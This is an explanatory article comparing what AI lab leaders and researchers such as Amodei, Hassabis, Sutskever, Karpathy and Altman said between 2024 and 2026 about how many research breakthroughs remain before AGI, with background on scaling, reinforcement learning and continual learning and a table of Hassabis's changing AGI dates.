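# How many research breakthroughs remain before AGI: what AI lab leaders and researchers said, 2024 to 2026

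## What is being counted when people count breakthroughs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that matches humans across the range of cognitive work, though people set the threshold differently. Between 2024 and 2026, several heads of AI companies and well-known researchers publicly estimated how much research still separates current systems from AGI, and some gave their estimate as a number of breakthroughs. A breakthrough here is a new idea that makes possible what more computing power and refinement of known methods would not.

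Lab leaders and researchers give roughly four answers to how many breakthroughs remain before AGI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the existing methods "may just be enough", which would make the number zero (*Dario Amodei*). Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind at the time, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026) that he thinks "one or two more big breakthroughs" remain (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, now at his own company, Safe Superintelligence, gave no number in November 2025 but told Patel that the field is back in an "age of research" (*Ilya Sutskever*). Andrej Karpathy, whom Fortune (2025) calls a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, will need about a decade of work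 before they can do the job of an employee or an intern (*Andrej Karpathy*).

### How developers make and run a current model

A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, across an enormous body of text and other data. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Meta's Llama 3, the example Patel used with Karpathy, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Karpathy thinks pretraining gives the network both knowledge and, quite separately, general procedures for recognizing and continuing patterns. He values the procedures more and suspects that having so much knowledge interferes with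 them.

The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the model towards whatever earns reward. The model works on a problem, perhaps in mathematics or programming, for what may be hundreds of thousands of steps. A grader scores the result, and the training procedure uses that score to adjust the weights for every step that led there. Sutskever explains that the basic version of this method teaches the model nothing until it has produced a complete solution, so learning from long tasks is slow. He expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate along the way how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. RL is easiest where a computer can check the answer, and Amodei says that it began with simple tasks such as mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading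 to many other kinds of work.

Two other things can improve a model's results after its release without changing its weights. The model can spend more computation on each answer, writing out a long chain of reasoning and dropping approaches that fail before it replies. Developers can also add software, usually called scaffolding, that lets it search the web, run code or operate a mouse and keyboard. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasts, counts these two with pretraining and RL as the four drivers of recent progress. In March 2025 he argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he writes that they were still working as of October 2026.

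The weights stay fixed from release until the developer trains a new version. What a user tells the model goes into the context window, the text and other input that the model can consult at once while it works. Karpathy compares what is in the weights to a hazy recollection of something one read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. A model that answers questions about a book from its weights will get things roughly right, but it does much better when the relevant chapter is in its context window. Patel estimated that training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 leaves about 0.07 bits in the weights for each token, while the model holds about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, about 35 million times as much. These figures compare storage space and shouldn't be read as a measure of understanding, but they help explain why a model can seem to learn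 quickly within a conversation and yet bring nothing from it to the next one, unless the scaffolding has saved some notes.

### Scaling, and how it differs from a new idea

Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data or parameters (the weights again) with known methods. Its great attraction is that the results are predictable. In pretraining, the model's prediction error, or loss *L*, falls with computing power *C* approximately as a power law,

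*L* = *a* · *C*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−*b*). If *b* were 0.05, for illustration, ten times the computing power would cut the loss by about 11%, and the next 11% would take ten times as much again. A company can therefore estimate what it will get before it pays. Sutskever calls this a very low-risk way of investing, and contrasts it with sending researchers off to come up with something. Amodei reports a similar regularity for RL, where scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, though Patel pointed out to him that nobody has published a scaling law for RL like the one for pretraining.

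The formula gives a model's loss but doesn't show which abilities will come with a lower loss, and much of the disagreement is about those abilities. Amodei's experience makes him optimistic. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Its successor, GPT-2, was trained on a wide range of web pages. Around then, he noticed that a model given a list of house sizes and prices would continue the pattern. More data of more kinds had been enough for it to do a crude linear regression, which nobody had trained it to do.

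A new idea, such as the Transformer, changes the recipe itself. Researchers at Google published this network design in 2017. It lets each token draw directly on the others in the text. The leading language networks before it mostly worked through a sentence one word at a time, which made poor use of chips built to do many calculations at once. Nearly all large language models now use the Transformer or a variant, and Karpathy says it learns patterns in audio and video just as readily.

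The other standard point of comparison is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* treats its 2016 victory over a top-ranked player as the lab's breakthrough. AlphaGo combined neural networks, which suggested moves and judged positions, with a search through possible continuations. Hassabis still cites it as a model for hybrid systems.

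Reasoning models are the most recent example. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, a few months later, came from applying RL to a pretrained language model until it learned to reason at length before answering. But they are hard to classify as either a new idea or more scaling. RL was already decades old. Sutskever describes the change as a move from one type of scaling to another, and admits that it becomes "a little bit ambiguous" whether using computing power more productively counts as scaling. Amodei sees hardly any break from earlier scaling. He argued in a 2017 document that clever techniques matter very little and that a handful of things matter, including computing power, broad data and a training objective that can keep being scaled. He sees RL as another such objective.

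Sometimes an idea works only after models have been scaled up. At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The project failed because an untrained network pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward to learn from. Developers now train such agents successfully on top of large language models. One could call the missing piece either a breakthrough or a bigger pretrained model, so people who agree on the history might still count differently. The distinction remains in use, however. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists the scaling of models and data separately from "technological paradigm shifts" among the routes that might lead beyond AGI to superintelligence.

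### The abilities most often called missing

People who think a breakthrough is missing usually point to something that current models do badly. The abilities they name overlap a good deal.

*Continual learning* means that a model keeps learning from new experience after its release, and retains what it learns, without a new training run. An employee gets better at a job over months, whereas a model with fixed weights is no more skilled at the end of a session than at the start. Hassabis said in January 2026 that nobody had yet worked out how to change the model itself over time. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the network already learned. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, calls this "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company to build agents that learn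 continuously.

*Long-term memory* means keeping what matters from earlier work and finding it when needed. It requires less than continual learning, since a system could do much of it with a well-kept file of notes, without changing its weights. Hassabis wants this memory to store only what is important, as he says the brain does.

*Long-range planning* means choosing steps now toward a distant goal and revising them as things change. Hassabis's example is a person who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten. He said in January 2026 that models could plan only over short periods. That may already be somewhat out of date, at least in software. In October, according to InternetUA's *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026), Karpathy described unreleased systems in which thousands of agents work together for weeks on a single large project.

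A *world model* is a system's internal simulation of how things behave, which it can use to predict and plan. A robot with a good world model could simulate many ways of moving before choosing one. Hassabis sees video generators as a beginning. They can produce ten or twenty seconds of a scene in which liquids and objects move plausibly, though not with physical accuracy.

*Consistency* means performing at a similar level on tasks of similar difficulty, without failing at easy things after succeeding at hard ones. Researchers often call the lack of it jaggedness. Sutskever describes a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second, then fixes the second but brings back the first. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that consistency was also among the problems Hassabis named in April 2026.

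*Human-like generalization* means doing well on cases unlike those in training, after as little practice as a person would need. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks current models are like the first, only more so. Amodei agrees that it is puzzling that models need trillions of tokens when humans see far fewer words, but he guesses that this difference probably doesn't matter.

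*Original discovery*, finally, means coming up with the question or the theory as well as the solution. Hassabis distinguishes solving a conjecture from proposing one worth solving, and his standard is something like Einstein's general relativity. In January 2026 he called the systems of that time "nowhere near that". The evidence on solving has grown since then. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. Mathematicians "may be poring over" them for a while, Karpathy said in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. But solutions to problems that humans posed would not meet Hassabis's test, regardless of how many there are.

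Counting each missing ability as a missing breakthrough gives a larger number than Hassabis or Amodei has in mind. Hassabis lists continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows and long-term planning alongside his estimate of "one or two" breakthroughs, so he must expect a single idea to supply several of these, or ordinary improvement to supply some. Amodei considers part of the same list engineering. He says a longer context window is a matter of training on longer inputs and finding room on the chips to serve them.

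### Who counts as an insider

An insider here is someone who leads or carries out research at a company that trains frontier models. Amodei and Hassabis both qualify. According to Mint, Hassabis had become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chair of DeepMind by October 2026. Sutskever runs a research company and formerly helped lead one of the largest laboratories. Karpathy is harder to classify. When he gave his decade estimate in October 2025, he was speaking from past experience in research and industry. He joined Anthropic's pretraining team only in May 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026).

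Such people may know more than outsiders because they use models months before the public does and see experiments that their companies never publish, including the failures. They also know what the next training run will try and how much computing power it will get. Karpathy has guessed that about 5,000 people have internal access to the strongest models, while some 20 million use frontier models professionally for technical work.

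Insiders keep some of what they know to themselves. The Decoder (2025) reported that Sutskever has ideas about how models could learn as efficiently as people do, but says that one can no longer speak freely about such things. Amodei mentioned "a bunch of ideas" for continual learning but described only one in any detail. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a lab already has an idea that would settle the matter. Inside access doesn't by itself produce agreement, since Amodei and Hassabis both had it in early 2026 and gave their different answers within about a month of each other.

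## The view that present methods are enough

Amodei has given the fullest argument that AGI needs no further breakthrough, mostly in answer to an objection that Patel adapted from Sutton and put to him in February 2026. Companies now build custom RL environments in which models practise using software such as Slack or a web browser, whereas people learn such programs on the job. Patel's objection was that if developers have to build in these skills one by one, the models must lack whatever allows people to learn, and the companies are scaling the wrong thing.

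### Amodei on learning on the job

Amodei expects RL to generalize as GPT-2's pretraining did, with skills carrying over to unfamiliar tasks once the training is varied enough. He denies that the aim is to teach each skill individually. On this account, a Slack environment serves to add variety, and a model trained on enough variety should handle programs it has never practised on.

He still has to explain why models need so much more practice than people. He suggests that a training run does part of what evolution did for humans, since a human brain starts with a good deal of structure that an untrained network lacks. He therefore places pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and what a person learns on the spot, and learning within the context window between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He offers no test of this analogy. If it is right, a training run shouldn't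 be compared to a childhood, and what matters is how fast a finished model learns from the material in its context window, which he thinks models already do very well.

Patel's test case was his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei thinks two things models already have, breadth of knowledge and a context window, could replace those months. Pretraining gives a model more knowledge than Amodei has of samurai history, baseball and electronics, and he thinks breadth like this might be enough to make models better than people at everything. A million tokens of context, he said, "can be days of human learning". A model working as an editor would read the past interviews, the edit history and the comments on Twitter, ask Patel and his staff questions, and do the job. One obstacle he mentioned is that models can't yet use computers reliably enough.

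Amodei's evidence comes from programming. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel thought programming was a special case, because the code is a written record of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei took this as support for his view, since a person might need six months to understand the code and the model gets the same understanding by reading it into its context window. Both points seem right. The example shows that reading can replace experience that has been written down, but it doesn't settle the case of an editor's feel for a good clip, which is mostly unwritten. Patel said that models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips, and that he has no way of helping them improve.

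A rough calculation shows how much longer the windows would have to be. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 67 hours to read a million words. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, enough to read 15 million words, or some 20 million tokens, at the same speed. At 320 kilobytes per token, Patel's figure for Llama 3, a window of that size would take up 6.4 terabytes of fast memory for a single user. Newer designs can store less per token, but Amodei means this kind of obstacle when he calls long context an engineering problem.

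Patel wasn't fully persuaded. He pointed out that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, and had stayed in the same range for roughly two years since. Users also report that models get worse at taking everything into account as the window fills. Amodei said this can happen when a developer trains a model on short inputs and then lets customers give it long ones. That may well be true, but he cited no results for windows of tens of millions of tokens.

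He doesn't rest everything on long windows, either. He told Patel that he didn't know for sure whether they and broad training would suffice, only that they would go a large part of the way. Anthropic is working on continual learning as well, so his forecast doesn't depend on doing without it. His "country of geniuses in a data center" is a large number of AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners and can use any interface available to a person working at a computer. He gave these estimates:

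| What Amodei expects | By when | How confident he is |
|---|---|---|
| The country of geniuses | Within ten years | 90%; later in the interview, 95% or 99% |
| The country of geniuses | Within one to three years | A hunch, about 50/50 |
| Models that do software engineering from end to end | Within one or two years | Very confident, barring outside shocks |
| Continual learning | Within one or two years | "A good chance" |

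Amodei assigns about half of the remaining 10% to events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other half is for doubt about work that nobody can quickly check, such as planning a Mars mission, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Patel replied that people get good at both kinds of work, so the distinction suggests that models don't generalize as people do. Amodei answered that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over substantially to the others. If his forecast fails, he expects the reason to be that those skills carry over only partly.

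Patel also asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if the country of geniuses was so close. Amodei said he was less sure how soon the revenue would follow, and that a company would go bankrupt if it bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing for 2027 and was wrong about its growth by a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, concedes that Anthropic's actions don't fully reflect his optimism but accepts his explanation. So the company's caution isn't much evidence that he privately doubts the technology.

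### Aschenbrenner's removable handicaps

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a related case in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power that goes into a model with improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. He estimated that each was growing about threefold a year, or about tenfold combined. He also included gains from "unhobbling", which means removing simple handicaps that keep models from using abilities they already have. He argued that removing a handicap can bring a large gain with few resources. For example, a model does much worse on a mathematics problem when it has to answer immediately than when it can write out its working.

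He said the chatbots of 2024 fell short of something like a remote worker in three ways. They couldn't reason about a problem for long, they couldn't operate a computer, and they started every task without any information about the employer or the project. He found it plausible that models would be doing the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

The first of these handicaps began to disappear within months, when OpenAI released o1. Computer use took longer. Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of how well models operate a computer, were perhaps 15% when Anthropic first released the feature and had reached 65 to 70% by February 2026. In September OpenAI said that its newest model could lay out a circuit board in design software and draft a tax return. The newcomer's ignorance of the job has been harder to fix. Longer context windows and saved notes help, but Patel was still complaining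 about essentially the same problem in 2026.

So Aschenbrenner was largely right about two of the three handicaps. But the word "handicap" implies that the ability was already there, which is doubtful for reasoning. Models could write out their working in 2024, but they needed a lot of RL to become good at it, and one could fairly describe that as teaching them something new.

### Altman's changing answers

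Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has changed his answer more often than Amodei has. On 1 November 2023 (the date given in the Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way*), a student at Cambridge asked him whether further scaling of language models would lead to AGI. "I think we need another breakthrough," he replied, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*. He said that a superintelligence ought to be able to discover new physics, and he didn't think that training a model to imitate human text would make it able to do so. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of deep learning, paraphrased this as deep learning "hitting a wall", which goes too far because Altman had also said that language models were still a long way from the peak of what they could do.

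Fourteen months later, in his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Time noted that OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had released o1 between the two statements, and Altman begins the essay by describing a move into "the next paradigm" of models that can reason. Perhaps he thought that the breakthrough he had asked for in Cambridge had arrived. He doesn't say so, but that would make the two statements consistent, and it would mean he came to think the known methods were enough only after a new one had been added.

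Altman's later remarks are harder to reconcile. On Kantrowitz's podcast, Windows Central reported, he suggested agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and moving on to superintelligence. He told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI or come very close to it. A few days later, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said he had meant this in a spiritual sense, and that AGI would still require "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one.

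In February 2026 Altman told student programmers at Stanford that anyone then in their second year "will graduate into a world with AGI in it", which means by about 2028 (The Stanford Daily, *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks*, 2026). Apparently in the same talk, he said, "I bet there is another new architecture to find," one that would improve on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on LSTMs, the networks that had led the field before it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, called this a significant retreat from the January 2025 essay.

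Marcus claims more in his headline than the quotation supports. Altman was saying where he would look for a "mega breakthrough", with AI's help. He didn't say that AGI requires one, and his promise to the students suggests that he thinks it doesn't. His remark to Forbes is a better reason to doubt that he should be grouped with Amodei, because many medium-sized breakthroughs would still go beyond present methods.

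By June he was defending scaling again, also at Stanford. He said betting against it "feels quite misguided to me", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. An OpenAI model had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture, which he took as proof that language models can find new knowledge. The result partly meets the test he had set in Cambridge, though it is mathematics rather than new physics. He admitted that language models "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that call for good judgment.

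### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI is here

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further than Altman. Earlier in 2026 he had put progress towards AGI at 80% and said the models were capable but "not fully connected to the world", according to techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model yet, and Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

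Some headlines left out Brockman's qualifications, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said only that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun. Android Authority pointed out that OpenAI itself isn't officially calling Astra AGI.

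How OpenAI trained Astra bears more directly on the number of breakthroughs. The company told reporters that this was its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 AI chips, and that other models had for the first time played a significant part in supervising the training. If Brockman is right about AGI, a great deal of scaling went into reaching it, but outsiders can't tell whether an unannounced idea did too.

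The ARC Prize Foundation didn't support the claim, saying of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", as Information Age reported. The model had done extremely well on the foundation's test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and compares its efficiency in working out what to do with that of people. On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt writes that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers one specific part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. Amodei had suggested a less formal test in February, saying that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it.

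By the end of November Altman and Brockman were writing about how far beyond people AI should go. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence and to pass each one only after showing that they have enough safeguards. They didn't propose a first limit. As a common measure they suggested perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is another way of writing the pretraining loss. With the loss *L* in natural-log units per token,

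perplexity = *e*^*L*,

so a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among seven or so equally likely ones. It makes sense to set limits in this unit only if a lower loss reliably brings greater ability.

### How far a trend carries the argument

The main difficulty with these arguments is that a trend shows only that the methods have worked so far. Methods that will stall just short of AGI would have produced the same record as methods that will reach it.

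The record is some evidence for this view, but how strong it is depends on where scaling was expected to stall, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone in 2019 thought scaling had a 50% chance of leading to AGI and, if it failed, was equally likely to stall at any of ten stages. After six stages without a stall, the probability of success rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%. If they had instead expected the hardest abilities to come last, and had put 80% of the chance of stalling on the final four stages, the same six successes would raise the probability only to about 56%.

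Amodei told Patel that he put the odds at 50/50 in 2019, when he first saw the effects of scaling, and that he now puts them at 90%. If he raised them only because scaling hasn't stalled so far, he would have to believe that about 89% of the original risk of stalling lay in the stages already completed. He may have evidence inside Anthropic that justifies this, but the public trend doesn't, because it can't show how hard the remaining stages are.

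Defenders of scaling can reply that people have predicted limits for years and that models have passed them. Altman recalls that when OpenAI began, many researchers thought AGI was a century away and expected existing approaches to level off. In October 2023 Bill Gates said that he didn't expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4. Sceptics who keep revising where progress will stop should eventually become less confident that it will. Defenders can also cite TheSequence's observation that most of the headline improvements in the frontier models of 2026 come from changes such as better data, longer context, stronger RL and tool use, with the Transformer still in place.

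This is a good reply to anyone who said that Transformers were finished. It works less well against Marcus's narrower claim that scaling alone wouldn't be enough, because developers did add RL for reasoning. Amodei counts that as more scaling, but if it was a new paradigm, as Altman says, then there has been one breakthrough since 2023, which is some reason to expect that another might be necessary. Amodei and Altman also admit much the same weakness. Amodei is unsure about work that nobody can quickly check, and Altman is unsure about long tasks that call for judgment, which are often the slowest to check. Models have passed predicted limits most convincingly in mathematics and code, where work is easy to check.

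## The view that one or two breakthroughs remain

Demis Hassabis accepts most of the case for scaling but has usually expected it to fall a little short of AGI. At an Axios event in San Francisco in December 2025, he said that developers would at the very least have to scale up language models, and guessed that AGI would turn out to have required one or two further breakthroughs as well. He meant ideas on the "Transformer level or AlphaGo level", as Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* reported, not the steady innovation that goes into scaling. He gave Kantrowitz the same number at Davos in January. He said that scaling up existing ideas might supply the missing abilities, but that if pushed he would probably bet against it.

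He told Kantrowitz he was sure that foundation models, the large pretrained networks such as Google's Gemini, would be a key component of AGI, but he was unsure whether it would need other components too. He disagrees with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers foundation models a dead end. In April he told Harry Stebbings, host of the 20VC podcast, that developers would build anything still missing on top of these models, according to a transcript from Versolexis.

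He also denies that scaling has stopped producing gains. In December he told Hannah Fry, who presents DeepMind's podcast, that people wrongly imagine only two possibilities, exponential gains or none. In the same interview, which Versolexis also transcribed, he said that Gemini 3 had improved enough to justify the investment. He added that models could generate their own training data in fields with checkable answers, such as code and mathematics. By April he called the returns from scaling very substantial but a bit smaller than at the start. He thought it was becoming harder to get the same gains from the same ideas, and that laboratories able to invent new ideas would pull ahead.

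That forecast suits DeepMind, since Hassabis credits Google and DeepMind with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry and says he would back them to make the next ones. He also says that a new algorithm that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it at a reasonable scale. A laboratory with many ideas therefore needs a great deal of computing power to find out which of them are good. He told Stebbings that computing power was the biggest bottleneck, both for testing ideas and for scaling.

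### What he thinks is missing, and why

His list has stayed much the same from one interview to the next: continual learning, memory, reasoning and long-term planning, and consistency.

Current models are "kind of frozen" when developers release them, he said in New Delhi in February, as Observer (2026) reported. The difficulty is adding new learning to a system that took months to train. He thinks the brain manages this partly in sleep, by replaying the day's memories and working some of them into what it already knows, a process he studied for his doctorate. DeepMind borrowed the idea in 2013 for a program that learned Atari games by repeatedly replaying stretches of past play. He also points to AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned without human examples. But these programs all worked in games, and he told Kantrowitz it remained to be seen whether such techniques would work in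 the real world.

He thinks this is already a practical problem for agents. In StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), a transcript of his April interview with the startup investor Y Combinator, he said that agents are useful for parts of tasks but don't adapt well to the particular setting where they are used. Until they do, people can't leave them to do a whole job unsupervised. Amodei thinks a long context window may largely make up for this.

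Hassabis is less satisfied with context windows. He calls them brute force because they store everything, including what is unimportant or mistaken. He says a million tokens holds only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, an assistant that watched its user's life for 16 hours a day would take in about 1.4 billion tokens in a month. With Patel's figure of 320 kilobytes per token, those would fill about 460 terabytes of fast memory. Hassabis argues that even if storage were unlimited, the system would still have to use resources to find what matters for the decision at hand. He sees a lot of room for new designs here, while Amodei sees mostly an engineering problem.

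His complaint about reasoning comes partly from playing chess against Gemini. As a former chess prodigy, he can tell from the model's written reasoning when it goes wrong. Sometimes the model considers a move, recognizes it as a blunder, finds nothing better, and plays it anyway. He suspects that models lack some ability to monitor their own thinking, and he would like systems that check a chain of reasoning as it happens and interrupt it if necessary. But he also said that one or two "tweaks" might fix such gaps, so he doesn't count this as clear evidence that a breakthrough is needed.

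Planning over years is harder. He told Stebbings that models are poor at it and at hierarchical planning, which means breaking a distant goal into smaller ones. He thinks a system needs a world model for this, and that text alone won't supply one, because people rarely write down things like the angle of a joint or the layout of a space. DeepMind has tried putting SIMA, an agent that acts in virtual worlds, inside scenes that its Genie model generates as SIMA moves. In principle, Genie could keep generating harder tasks for SIMA indefinitely. But Genie may also generate false physics, so DeepMind is using game engines to help make a test of physical accuracy.

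Consistency may be one of the biggest problems, he told Stebbings. Models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they make elementary mistakes when a question is worded differently. Human experts don't usually fail at simpler versions of problems in their own field, he said in New Delhi, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. Some failures have mundane causes. For example, a model may miscount the letters in a word because it receives tokens rather than separate letters. He told Fry that developers can fix each such cause and then see which failures remain. Models also answer when they should decline to. They calculate a probability for each next token, but these probabilities don't measure how likely a whole statement is to be true.

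These explanations suggest how one or two ideas could cover Hassabis's long list of problems, although he doesn't group them this way himself. A method for selecting what matters from experience and storing it in the model's weights would provide continual learning and much of the memory he wants. A reliable way to search through possible steps, with a world model to predict their results, would help with reasoning, planning and probably consistency.

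The second of these would resemble AlphaGo. He told Fry that today's models have the first half of AlphaGo's design, broad knowledge learned from people, but that nobody yet knows how to add search on top of that knowledge that works as reliably as AlphaGo's did. DeepMind is now retrying some of its methods from that period at current scale. One of his breakthroughs could be an old idea that finally works on a large model, as reinforcement learning did for reasoning in 2024.

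### Even odds, and half the effort

Hassabis has put the chance that AGI needs another big idea at about 50-50. He has also said that DeepMind puts about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, but he didn't think the odds were even when he described that split. He made the two remarks months apart, and after describing the split to Fry in December, he immediately went on to bet that AGI would need both.

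In 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), published on April 7, Hassabis told Stebbings that there "might be a 50/50 chance" that something requiring a breakthrough was missing. He gave about the same odds in the Y Combinator interview, published on April 29. There he said that DeepMind works on both possibilities, but did not say how it divides its effort. The December split is approximate, because he counts improvements to scaling as innovation too.

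By April he had moved some way towards Amodei's view. In December he suspected that AGI would need one or two breakthroughs, in January he was probably still of that view, and in April he wouldn't bet either way on whether any were needed. If the odds that any are needed are even, and one and two are then equally likely, the average is 0.75 breakthroughs. He was speaking off the cuff each time, so the change may be smaller than his wording suggests. But in May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he also spoke of growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, which also suggests a shift towards Amodei's view.

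Hassabis said that AGI requires abilities that current systems lack, but he called it 50-50 whether any of them requires a breakthrough. Summaries of these interviews tend to leave out this uncertainty. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reported that AGI still requires several major advances, including continual learning and better memory. StationLM's summary above its transcript describes the missing pieces as probably one or two major innovations.

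He has given much less support for his upper limit. He told Y Combinator he didn't think there were more than one or two big ideas left to find, but he didn't say why there couldn't be four. The grouping above makes a small number plausible but doesn't establish it. An accurate count of the remaining ideas in 2016, just after AlphaGo's victory, would have had to include the Transformer, which hadn't been published yet. A system that could learn continually might also reveal problems that nobody can see in models that stop learning after training.

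### From "five to ten years" to "two to three"

Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI have changed much more than his estimate of how many breakthroughs remain. Marcus (2026) contrasted two of those dates in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, but Hassabis gave at least eight between December 2025 and October 2026.

| When | Occasion | His estimate | In calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
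| December 2025 | Axios summit, San Francisco | 5 to 10 years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 | Axios |
| January 2026 | Podcast recording at Davos | 5 to 10 years | Early 2031 to early 2036 | Kantrowitz |
| February | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 5 to 8 years | Early 2031 to early 2034 | Business Standard |
| Early April | 20VC podcast | "A very good chance" within 5 years | By spring 2031 | Versolexis |
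| Late April | Y Combinator interview | About 2030 | About 2030 | StationLM |
| May | Interview after Google's developer conference | About 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 | Axios |
| About ten days after the conference | Talk at Stanford | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | Marcus |
| October | Wall Street Journal profile | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Mint |

The ranges don't all mean the same thing. In a 2025 interview with Wired, which Askhoma transcribed, he put the chance of AGI in the next five to ten years at perhaps 50%. If he still meant that in December and January, he saw a substantial chance of later dates, and "a very good chance" within five years was a bigger change than it looks. His latest estimate is again close to the one he gave early in 2025, when he said AGI was probably three to five years away, or between 2028 and 2030.

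When Stebbings asked in April whether his view had changed over time, Hassabis answered "Not really." Around 2010, he and Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who is now its chief AGI scientist, extrapolated the growth of computing power and the progress of algorithms and concluded that AGI would take about 20 years. Hassabis said they were pretty much on track. The Decoder repeated that his assessment hadn't changed since 2010, but in February he had said five to eight years, a range that starts after 2030 and runs to 2034. Legg's forecast assumes that better algorithms will keep arriving at roughly their past rate, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many will be breakthroughs. Altman gave the most similar count in Cambridge in 2023, when he said AGI needed one more breakthrough, but he has given several different answers since.

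In August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He cited the closeness of AGI in his memo to staff, according to Euronext. The move adds little to what he had already said about dates. It freed him from daily management to concentrate on the future of AI, which could suggest that he believed his own dates, but there were many other possible reasons for a reorganization. Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Jeff Dean and several colleagues were leaving to start their own firm, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The flagship version of Google's latest Gemini model was also late.

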